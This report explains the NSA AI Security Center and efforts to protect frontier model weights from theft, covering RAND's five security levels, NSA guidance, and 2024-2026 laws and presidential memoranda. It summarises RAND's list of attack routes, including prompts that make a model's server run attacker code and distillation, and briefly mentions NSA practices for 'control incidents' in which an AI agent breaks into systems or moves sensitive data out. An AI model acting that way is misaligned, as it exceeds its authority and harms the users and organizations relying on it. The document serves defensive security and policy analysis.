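# The NSA AI Security Center and the Protection of Frontier AI Model Weights

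## Why the NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. On 28 September 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced that the agency was setting up an AI Security Center. One reason he gave was that foreign states would try to steal American AI. Since October 2026 the center has been called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and laws and presidential orders have tied it more closely to the companies that build frontier models, which are at least as capable as any other models when they are built.

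The most valuable thing a thief could take from a frontier AI company is a file containing its model's weights. The research organization RAND's 2024 report on AI security focuses on protecting those weights, and its five security levels have become the usual scale for judging a developer's defences.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. RAND (2024) focused on weights because they embody nearly everything a developer pays for: computing power, data and research into better training methods. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of those resources to build an equivalent model, but a thief with a copy of the weights would need only the network's architecture, or layout, and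 enough computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Running the model costs far less than training it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, for less than the reported cost of training GPT-4.

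A thief can also alter the copy, for example by removing its safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found that adapting a model whose developer has published the weights typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. The same is true of a stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the thief would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that push a developer to be careful.

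Still, a thief who steals the weights lacks other things needed to use them, most obviously hardware. RAND's price per token dates from a time when models mostly answered straight away. Newer models work through a problem at length first, so each answer costs more. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered a future in which spending on training levels off while models use a hundred times more computation per task. The thief would still avoid the cost of training, but running the stolen model on the scale of a leading company would cost far more than that. Ord concluded that weights would become less worth securing. That conclusion depends on training budgets levelling off, but a thief has to pay the running costs either way.

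A foreign state may also be short of chips. The law and policy journal Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 74 percent. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state short of chips, such as Russia, could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since OpenAI could serve customers more cheaply.

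*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Knowledge of those methods is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and the weights reveal only some of it. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the architecture and not much else from the weights, but adds that an intruder skilled enough to reach them has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. In testimony to a congressional commission in April 2026, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared this to chipmaking. A thief with the designs for an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, would struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of engineers' unwritten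 experience. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) also warns that this protection is weakening, because companies now record such knowledge digitally so that AI systems can use it.

A stolen copy also loses value over time, as its developer builds better versions and other developers catch up. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a $78 million model would cost about $20 million to match after one year and $5 million after two. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so stealing a model already on sale might save a Chinese developer little more than half a year.

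A country has more reason to steal a model that nobody outside the company can use. Banerjee imagines an internal model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that stole it could use it in its own research and close the gap much faster. Lohn gave the commission a real example. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was very good at finding security flaws in software, and had not released it to the public. Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. He thought China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, because its companies compete more on cheap, widely available models than on having the best one.

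The case for concentrating on protecting the weights rather than the know-how is partly that it looks feasible. A researcher can carry an idea out in their head, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, adds that hardly anyone needs direct access to the weights, even inside the company, since staff and customers can send the model questions without it. A developer can therefore keep the weights somewhere very hard to copy from and still run a business on them. Brundage also argues that most AI hardware is used to run models rather than train them, so it matters a good deal who holds the best weights.

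### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA collects signals intelligence, the contents and traces of foreign communications, for policymakers and the armed forces. It also does cybersecurity, which it describes as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. NSA's *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum* (2022) defines national security systems as the government networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. Doing both jobs helps the NSA counter theft, because it may learn from listening to foreign spies which American companies they are after, and can warn those companies.

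The NSA's formal authority is narrower than its knowledge. Its director is also the National Manager for national security systems, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) now defines that role. New Kerala (2026) reported that the memorandum replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. It lets the National Manager issue emergency directives, set minimum requirements for cryptography and direct technical security measures across government networks.

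The NSA's traditional duties give it no general responsibility for how a private AI company guards its commercial models. The company's data center is not a government network, and a company with a valuable secret joins the defense industrial base only if it sells to the military. The NSA's role is less clear-cut for developers that take Pentagon contracts. Lohn identifies the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, as the body responsible for risk in the information technology sector. He suggests that CISA might be able to order developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches, though layoffs had left it understaffed. He sees the NSA's center in a supporting role, warning companies about threats and learning from what they report.

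### The announcement

According to Brody, Nakasone told a security conference in 2019 that the country had to protect the defense sector better "from intellectual property theft", and presented the NSA's new cybersecurity directorate as part of the answer. Four years later, at the National Press Club in Washington, he applied the same thinking to AI.

The NSA had just finished a study of how it would use AI. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reports that the study found a "clear need" to focus on AI security. Nakasone said the NSA had "particular responsibilities" in this area because of its role as manager for national security systems and its ties to defense contractors. According to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), he reasoned that the military and its suppliers were building AI into weapons, cyber defences and other systems, that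 adversaries were developing their own AI, and that the NSA expected those adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied AI.

That argument concerns the AI the military uses. Theft is more prominent in the Associated Press account, which Fortune published as *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The AP reported that the study had identified "securing AI models from theft and sabotage" as a major national security challenge.

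Breaking Defense and the Defense Department's news service both quote Nakasone as saying, "We must also ensure that malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities ...". The department's account, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), also quotes him as saying that adversaries had for decades relied on "theft and exploitation of our intellectual property" and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it".

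Nakasone does not mention weights in any of these accounts. The terms "capabilities" and "intellectual property" could cover weights, as well as source code, research methods and chip designs, but he did not say which he meant. He also defined AI security broadly, as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" and from digital attack, theft and damage.

Nakasone placed the AI Security Center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with defense contractors and other companies. He explained that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The new center would bring together the agency's scattered work on AI security. It would use foreign intelligence to help write guidance and develop methods for evaluating the security of AI systems and frameworks for judging risk. Its stated goal was the safe adoption of AI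 in national security systems and the defense industrial base. Nakasone also promised to help companies across industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property" and stop them. The partners he named were American industry, the national laboratories, universities, the other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and selected foreign partners.

So the center had a military purpose, along with an offer to industry. Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023) similarly reported that much of the work would concern how intelligence agencies and defense contractors could use AI safely and keep their own tools from being hacked. The center has since described a broader purpose that isn't restricted to military systems. On the center's web page, the NSA says the goal is to "defend the Nation's AI" by working with industry, universities and other parts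 of government.

Nakasone did not say who would run the center, how many people it would have or when it would be fully operational. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Axios that very few people know how to secure AI and that putting them together would let them work on the most important problems. Axios also noted that many of the threats the center was meant to counter had apparently not yet appeared, which is consistent with Lohn's view that China long had limited reason to steal AI. Nobody at the Press Club announced a theft, and the NSA was preparing for thefts it expected.

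### Nakasone since leaving the NSA

Nakasone was already due to leave the NSA when he announced the center, and he left in early February 2024, according to heise online's *Former head of NSA and ex-general joins the OpenAI Board of Directors*. On 13 June 2024, less than nine months after announcing a government center to help AI developers, he joined the board of one of them, OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee.

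When OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment, it listed "securing our sensitive model weights" among the tasks central to its mission, along with protecting its supercomputers and its customers' data. In his own statement in the announcement, Nakasone spoke of his public service and of making artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial.

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, attacked Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board the next day. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products", he wrote, arguing that a company could have only one reason for putting an NSA director on its board (Roytburg, 2024). Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already praised the choice in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). He called Nakasone a "huge get", the most respected figure in the security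 world, with a realistic view of China. Warner's praise is a good answer to doubts about Nakasone's qualifications, but it doesn't address distrust of the NSA itself.

Since then, Nakasone has often talked about China but has said very little about protecting models from it. In September 2024 he told reporters that Beijing was his "number one focus area". Asked about OpenAI, he described the committee's work before the company released its o1 model, which covered how safe the model was, how sure the members were of that, and how the release would go. The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt* (2024) includes no comments from him about theft.

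Model weights did not come up in The Record's long interview with Nakasone in early 2025, *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, although several topics gave him a chance to raise them. He said that Chinese hackers had outgrown every other adversary in scale and sophistication, and that the United States had not talked enough about what this meant for its intellectual property. He complained that businesses take almost six months to find an intruder in their networks and another two to remove it. He wanted "radical partnerships" in which government shares its intelligence with companies and universities, which is close to what he had set up the center to do. Asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had just startled the American industry, he talked about where it stores users' data and the need for a national AI strategy. He also said he had no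 relationship with the government at the time because he was in a cooling-off period.

In March 2026 Nakasone, who was still on OpenAI's board, defended Anthropic, one of its main competitors. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI had signed a deal for use in classified Pentagon systems. At a conference in California, Nakasone said the label was wrong and that the country needed all its large AI companies "to be partnering with our government", according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). His comments there on surveillance are the closest he has come to answering Snowden. He said Americans instinctively see government surveillance as bad and need to be able to trust that the NSA and the other intelligence agencies follow the letter of the law.

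## What RAND and the NSA advised in 2024 on protecting weights

The AI Security Center published its first guidance in April 2024, less than seven months after Nakasone announced the center. RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, in May. RAND's report was written for the companies that build frontier models, while the NSA's guidance was for organizations that run models built by others and includes less than a page of advice on weights.

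### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Another six interviewees were government specialists in information security, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and work on insider threats. RAND's acknowledgements include two former senior NSA officials, Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger. The researchers also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage of real attacks.

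RAND compiled a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It included most of them because someone had already used them successfully against a real computer system. It made exceptions for some attacks specific to AI, which most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and for a few state techniques that had never become public but that several experts vouched for.

RAND's list has nine categories of attack. An attacker can run code on the company's machines, usually through a software flaw, or steal an employee's password. They can break the system that controls access, or avoid it by finding a spare copy of the weights on a less protected server. Some attacks go through the model itself, such as a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code. The list also includes distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the first one's outputs to copy some of its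 abilities without stealing the weights. Other attackers tap communications or pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off. They can also get into the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

Much of the threat is mundane. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Some attacks are physical, such as the 2007 raid on a Chicago data center by masked thieves.

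RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
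| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

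An OC4 operation is routine for a leading state, which can run more than 100 a year. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but it is more cautious about SL5, saying a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

Experts scored every attack for every class of attacker, and RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which level. A score of 1 meant a single operation had little chance of succeeding against an average technology company with basic defences, and a score of 5 meant it had a good chance. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1, then adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation. Eight attacks scored 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

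### What each level requires

SL1 is ordinary good practice. Staff need more than a password to log in, the company encrypts the weights and keeps them mainly with a standard cloud provider, and a log records who has opened them. SL2 applies the basics more strictly and across the whole company. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, staff need a physical security key to reach them, and an outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure. SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

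At SL3 the developer must assume that the attacker already has access, perhaps as an employee. Even authorized staff can no longer read the weights freely. They use software that makes copying difficult, or they work on an isolated machine in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggested limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 who can use the isolated machines, and 20 who can make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The developer screens everyone with access every six months and hires an elite team to attack its systems, starting with the source code and an employee's login.

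SL4 is meant to stop intelligence agencies, and RAND advises against relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. The developer keeps the weights on physically separate systems, with hardware that limits how much data can leave. It uses confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected part of the chip so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. Staff leave phones and USB sticks outside. The security team has about 100 people, including at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level hacking, and it can veto product decisions.

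At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. For serving customers, RAND proposed a tamperproof box, which nobody had yet built, that would store the weights and run the model but could not output the weights. The developer also supervises everyone who enters the room where the weights are kept, protects its executives, and guards the weights as strictly as the government guards top secret intelligence.

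The required number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it is expected to hold when all the others have failed. States collect software flaws that vendors don't yet know about, and could use several in one operation.

### Why so much depends on copying speed

An example helps explain these measures. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a thief could copy the file out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take about 11.6 days. The security team would probably be too late to stop the fast theft but would have a reasonable chance of catching the slow one.

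RAND suggested limits much lower than a megabyte per second. In one SL3 arrangement, researchers can run any code on a server that sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, transferring the terabyte would take about 285 years.

A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND warns that a model can still work well with four bits per weight, which would halve the file in this example, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the amount worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file. A tenth of this file is 100 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to copy on the fast connection and a little over a day on the slow one.

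A speed limit also has to apply to every copy. If a researcher leaves a second copy on a server with an ordinary connection, a thief can still steal the weights in 13 minutes, so RAND recommends keeping few copies, all under central control. Narrow interfaces also matter, because an engineer can extract the whole model by repeatedly running a tool that returns just one weight at a time. RAND notes that popular debugging and research software gives full access to the weights and therefore doesn't meet SL3.

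Output limits are harder to apply to a service with paying customers. At SL4, RAND suggested limiting the data that leaves a protected setup each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes in this example. A service that sends its customers ten billion words a day, at six bytes a word, puts out 60 gigabytes every day. The developer could divide that traffic among many separately limited machines, as RAND allows, but each machine would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be very useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others expected them to seriously harm the service without stopping thieves.

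### What developers could do soon and what would take years

RAND gave frontier developers eight urgent priorities, most of which it thought achievable within about a year. It advised them to make a security plan that covers the full range of threats, move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces. It also advised them to start insider-threat programs, add layers of defence, hire outside red teams skilled enough to imitate real attackers, and adopt confidential computing, which it acknowledged would be harder than the rest. Most of the list comes from SL3, and in 2024 no part of it was fully in place across the frontier companies.

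RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. It recommended starting early on the tamperproof device, hardware that limits outgoing data, and isolated networks for training and research. It doubted that companies would do this work unless someone pressed them to.

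RAND thought developers would probably need help from "the national security community" to reach SL5, and advised them to consult national security agencies about the tamperproof enclosure in particular. For SL4, it suggested that counterintelligence agencies help, if possible, to check the reliability of staff with direct access. RAND didn't work out which agency should do what, because it limited the study to steps that companies could take themselves.

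### How far to trust the levels

RAND based its security levels on expert judgement and did not test them by attacking systems built to meet them. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

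There was much more agreement about SL1 and SL2, and about the danger from insiders. A claim that one company has reached SL2 therefore has firmer support than a claim that another has reached SL4, even if both have installed everything on RAND's list.

The list of attacks may also be too short. Most state hackers stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND assumed that the thief would be a foreign state working in secret. A developer would have a much harder time protecting its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it. RAND presented the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for auditors to certify.

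### The center's guidance on running AI systems

NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) on 15 April. The AI Security Center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its press release, NSA (2024) said the advice was for owners of national security systems and companies in the defense industrial base that run AI systems developed by others, but that other organizations could use it too. For advice on designing and building AI systems, the center referred readers to guidelines that British and partner agencies issued in 2023.

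The guidance is mostly ordinary IT security applied to AI. Its section on weights makes three recommendations. Organizations should harden the interfaces that give access to the weights, for example by returning only the data a task needs. They should protect the hardware where they can, by disabling unused communication features and blocking the signals that equipment gives off. They should also "aggressively isolate" the stored weights, perhaps in a separate, highly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device normally used for encryption keys. Elsewhere, the NSA recommends encrypting the weights and requiring two people to act together to access them.

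These measures appear at several RAND security levels. Encryption with well-protected keys is part of SL2, and hardened interfaces are part of SL3. RAND introduces isolated storage and protection against stray signals at SL4, and keeping the weights inside a security module resembles its proposal for SL5. But the NSA sets no limits on outgoing data or on the number of people with access, and it doesn't divide attackers into classes. An organization could follow all of the NSA's advice on weights without knowing whether it could stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

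The center's explanation of why weights matter is very close to RAND's. Both say that weights "uniquely represent" the result of "challenging prerequisites for training advanced" models. The center's authors may well have read RAND's 2023 interim report, although they don't list it among their sources.

The guidance has some value even for frontier developers. If a developer lets a defense contractor run its model on the contractor's own computers, the contractor has a copy of the weights. A thief can target whichever copy is easier to reach, so good security at the contractor also protects the developer. But the guidance offers little to a developer deciding how to guard its own copy.

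General Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone as NSA director, talked about the center's purpose at a cybersecurity conference in Washington in early September 2024. According to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Haugh thought the center could help with "the protection of intellectual property", which covers theft, and with "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly", which seems to be more about misuse. At another conference that year, he said the country had to learn to "protect our nation's competitive advantage in AI from foreign cyber attacks", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Like Nakasone, he didn't mention weights in these remarks.

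Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with the big frontier companies. The team would tell them what the NSA knew about foreign states that were targeting or misusing AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. A company would need that kind of information to judge whether it faces an OC3 or an OC5 attacker, and RAND's public scale can't provide it.

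### Nevo's 2025 plan for reaching SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo addressed how the government should help, a question RAND had left open. Nevo argued that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. A foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for wartime use doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

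The plan covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and joint security operations, with the White House coordinating the agencies. Nevo wanted the NSA to help audit the software that AI companies depend on, but gave its AI Security Center no specific job. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would also lead quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception of staff. Developers can't simply buy this kind of test, because commercial testers can't fully imitate a state. Intelligence agencies would report regularly on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances so that company staff could read the reports.

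The most expensive part is a data center built to SL5. Nevo proposed a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that could run models but not train them, and finally full-scale centers costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centers and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the national laboratories.

Nevo argues that the country could develop the tools now and decide later whether any model needed them, so the work would not in itself slow AI down. That is a good argument for the study and the pilots, whose expense is small next to the risk of starting years too late. It is weaker for a full-scale center, which someone would have to fund before knowing whether it was needed. Nevo also suggests using the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical after training. That would work only if nobody had copied the weights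 before the move.

### Guarding ideas as well as weights

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train models efficiently, keeps the five classes of attacker and adds a second set of security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new. The new levels supplement the protection of weights. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

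Insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because they can be tiny. Under the 400-kilobyte hourly limit, a terabyte of weights would take 285 years to steal, but a four-kilobyte description of a training method would take 36 seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models was one of the most important ideas in the field, and it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

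Insights are also scattered across a company, so attacks that matter little for weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, become serious. The experts worried most about people, including staff who reveal too much at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee secrets from projects they aren't cleared to see.

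Since a company can't lock its insights in one place, the main defence is to ensure few people know all of them. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments, and at level 4 the company separates them with encryption and restricts staff travel. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected insights ends, and some staff might live on site. These restrictions would especially hinder AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

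The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they disagreed on whether they would be worth it. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals. Most of those from the intelligence community told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that a company trying to keep out a foreign state would need them.

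## How law and presidential orders gave the center a role with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

No law required the NSA to have an AI Security Center when Nakasone announced it, and a later director could have closed it. Congress gave the center a basis in law in December 2024, and a year later added guidance on preventing theft to its work. In June 2026 President Trump told the NSA to form partnerships with AI companies through the center. None of these steps requires a company to protect its weights.

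### The center becomes law

In section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress told the NSA director to establish the center within 90 days, although it had already been running for more than a year. The center must promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. It must also write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which means extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. AGORA, an archive of AI laws kept at Georgetown University, reproduces the section as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*.

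An attacker who reconstructs a model by querying it fits that definition, but a spy who copies the weights with a stolen password fits it less clearly, because the definition is about studying a system rather than taking it. The director may add other functions, so the NSA could work on weight theft, but section 6504 didn't require it to.

The NSA can't close the center before December 2027, three years after the act became law. It must also send the congressional intelligence committees its reasons six months before any closure.

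An earlier Senate draft, which AGORA lists as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have brought the center into regular contact with AI companies by having it run a subsidized test bed where outside researchers could study the security of companies' models, with the companies' consent. Congress dropped the test bed from the final act. Even so, officials wanted ties with the leading AI companies to stop foreign states from tampering with their models or stealing their advances, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024).

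### From a playbook to guidance

On 11 June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have required the NSA director, acting through the center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems from theft. The director would have decided which systems qualified. The bill's examples included systems that match human experts at hacking, biological weapons work or improving themselves.

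Its definition of theft covered the unauthorized copying of models, weights, architectures or "core algorithmic insights", whether through hacking, an insider, stray signals from equipment or a public interface. The playbook had to identify the weak points of developers and their data centers and the information that would help a thief most, and set out ways to detect and stop an attack.

The NSA would also have had to say whether any level of security needed substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. Such a project resembles the government-owned data centers Nevo proposed the same year. The bill would have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect models from foreign states, a description that fits RAND.

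According to AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026. A similar Senate bill, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, had advanced no further by February. A much shorter requirement did become law on 18 December 2025, as section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The table compares the bill with the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

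| Subject | H.R. 3919, proposed | Section 6601, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | The NSA must write a playbook against theft | The NSA must write guidance against theft |
| Attackers | Foreign states and other well-resourced groups | Foreign states |
| Model weights | Named twice | Not named |
| Algorithmic insights | Named | Not named |
| Contact with developers | Compulsory for the NSA: review company documents, interview experts, hold roundtables, visit facilities | Optional: the NSA "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" |
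| Computing resources for partners | No provision | The NSA may provide them |
| Deadline | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | Public version compulsory, classified annex allowed | Publication compulsory, but it may be classified |
| Government-run secure project | The NSA must analyse it | No provision |
| Power to regulate companies | None | None |

The missing word "weights" probably matters least, because Section 6601 requires the NSA to identify whatever would help a foreign state make progress on advanced AI if the state obtained it. The NSA could hardly do that without covering weights in its guidance.

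The loss of the deadline matters more, because the NSA can now take as long as it likes. If Congress had enacted the bill's timetable on the same day as section 6601, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026. The NSA must "publish" the guidance, but it can do so in classified form and choose which companies see it, so the public may never learn whether it has complied. The duty would presumably end if the NSA closed the center, because Congress made the guidance one of the center's functions.

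The bill therefore gave Congress an option between regulating AI companies and leaving them alone. Its requirements applied to the NSA, and developers would have been free to ignore the playbook.

### What the NSA has published since

Nearly a year after section 6601 became law, no public NSA document can be identified as the guidance it requires. The agency has published a good deal on related subjects. In March 2026 it issued guidance on weaknesses in the AI supply chain, including data, models, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). Section 6601 also covers the supply chain, but the stated concern of the March guidance was the security of AI systems as more organizations use them. In April the NSA (2026) joined Australian and other agencies in advising organizations on how to carefully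 adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

A September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA comes closer to addressing theft by a foreign state, but *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a warning about distillation. In October the NSA (2026) and partner agencies issued ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that its user didn't intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data out of it. A developer could use some of the same monitoring to catch a human thief, though the practices are meant for incidents that the AI system causes.

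The NSA may have given some companies a classified version of the theft guidance. If so, it has not announced it.

### The partnerships in NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Most of it concerns getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but Section 4(c) requires the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center", to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The defense secretary (whom the administration calls the Secretary of War), the energy secretary and the Director of National Intelligence share the task. The deadline was 3 October 2026, 120 days after the signing.

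The agencies have to seek partnerships, but companies can refuse them. The memorandum lists six kinds of help that a partnership "may include", so an agency could omit any of them. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), suggests what most of these would involve. The researchers interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, partly to learn where developers most needed help.

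Threat intelligence comes first on the list. One industry interviewee told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends companies too much technical detail, which they can often get themselves, and too little analysis to guide executives' decisions. The government can share classified analysis by giving selected employees security clearances, but they need secure rooms to read it and can't freely pass it on to colleagues. The government can also write declassified summaries, which reach more people but contain less detail.

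The agencies could also run joint red-team exercises. Government teams can use classified knowledge of how foreign states operate, and they can test for longer. One CISA team spent eight months testing a federal agency, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months.

Helping companies vet their staff addresses the insider threat, which worried RAND's experts in 2024. Mitch and colleagues compare this help to the government's existing screening of transportation workers. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't see intelligence files that might connect the applicant to a foreign spy service.

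The memorandum also offers joint research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". Mitch and colleagues suggest building tamper-resistant hardware modules large enough for frontier models, testing confidential computing at the scale of the largest data centers, and developing better limits on outgoing data. RAND had proposed all three in 2024 for its higher security levels, and the hardware module is the closest equivalent to RAND's tamperproof box.

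Another item is better physical and digital security for data centers. The Energy Department may help more than the NSA with physical security, because its laboratories have long guarded nuclear weapons secrets.

The last item is technical support of the kind the NSA gives the defense industrial base. The NSA offers defense contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, which look for ways into a network. A frontier developer with no military contract would not normally qualify, so this is the clearest extension of the center's role. It also needs the least preparation, because the service already exists.

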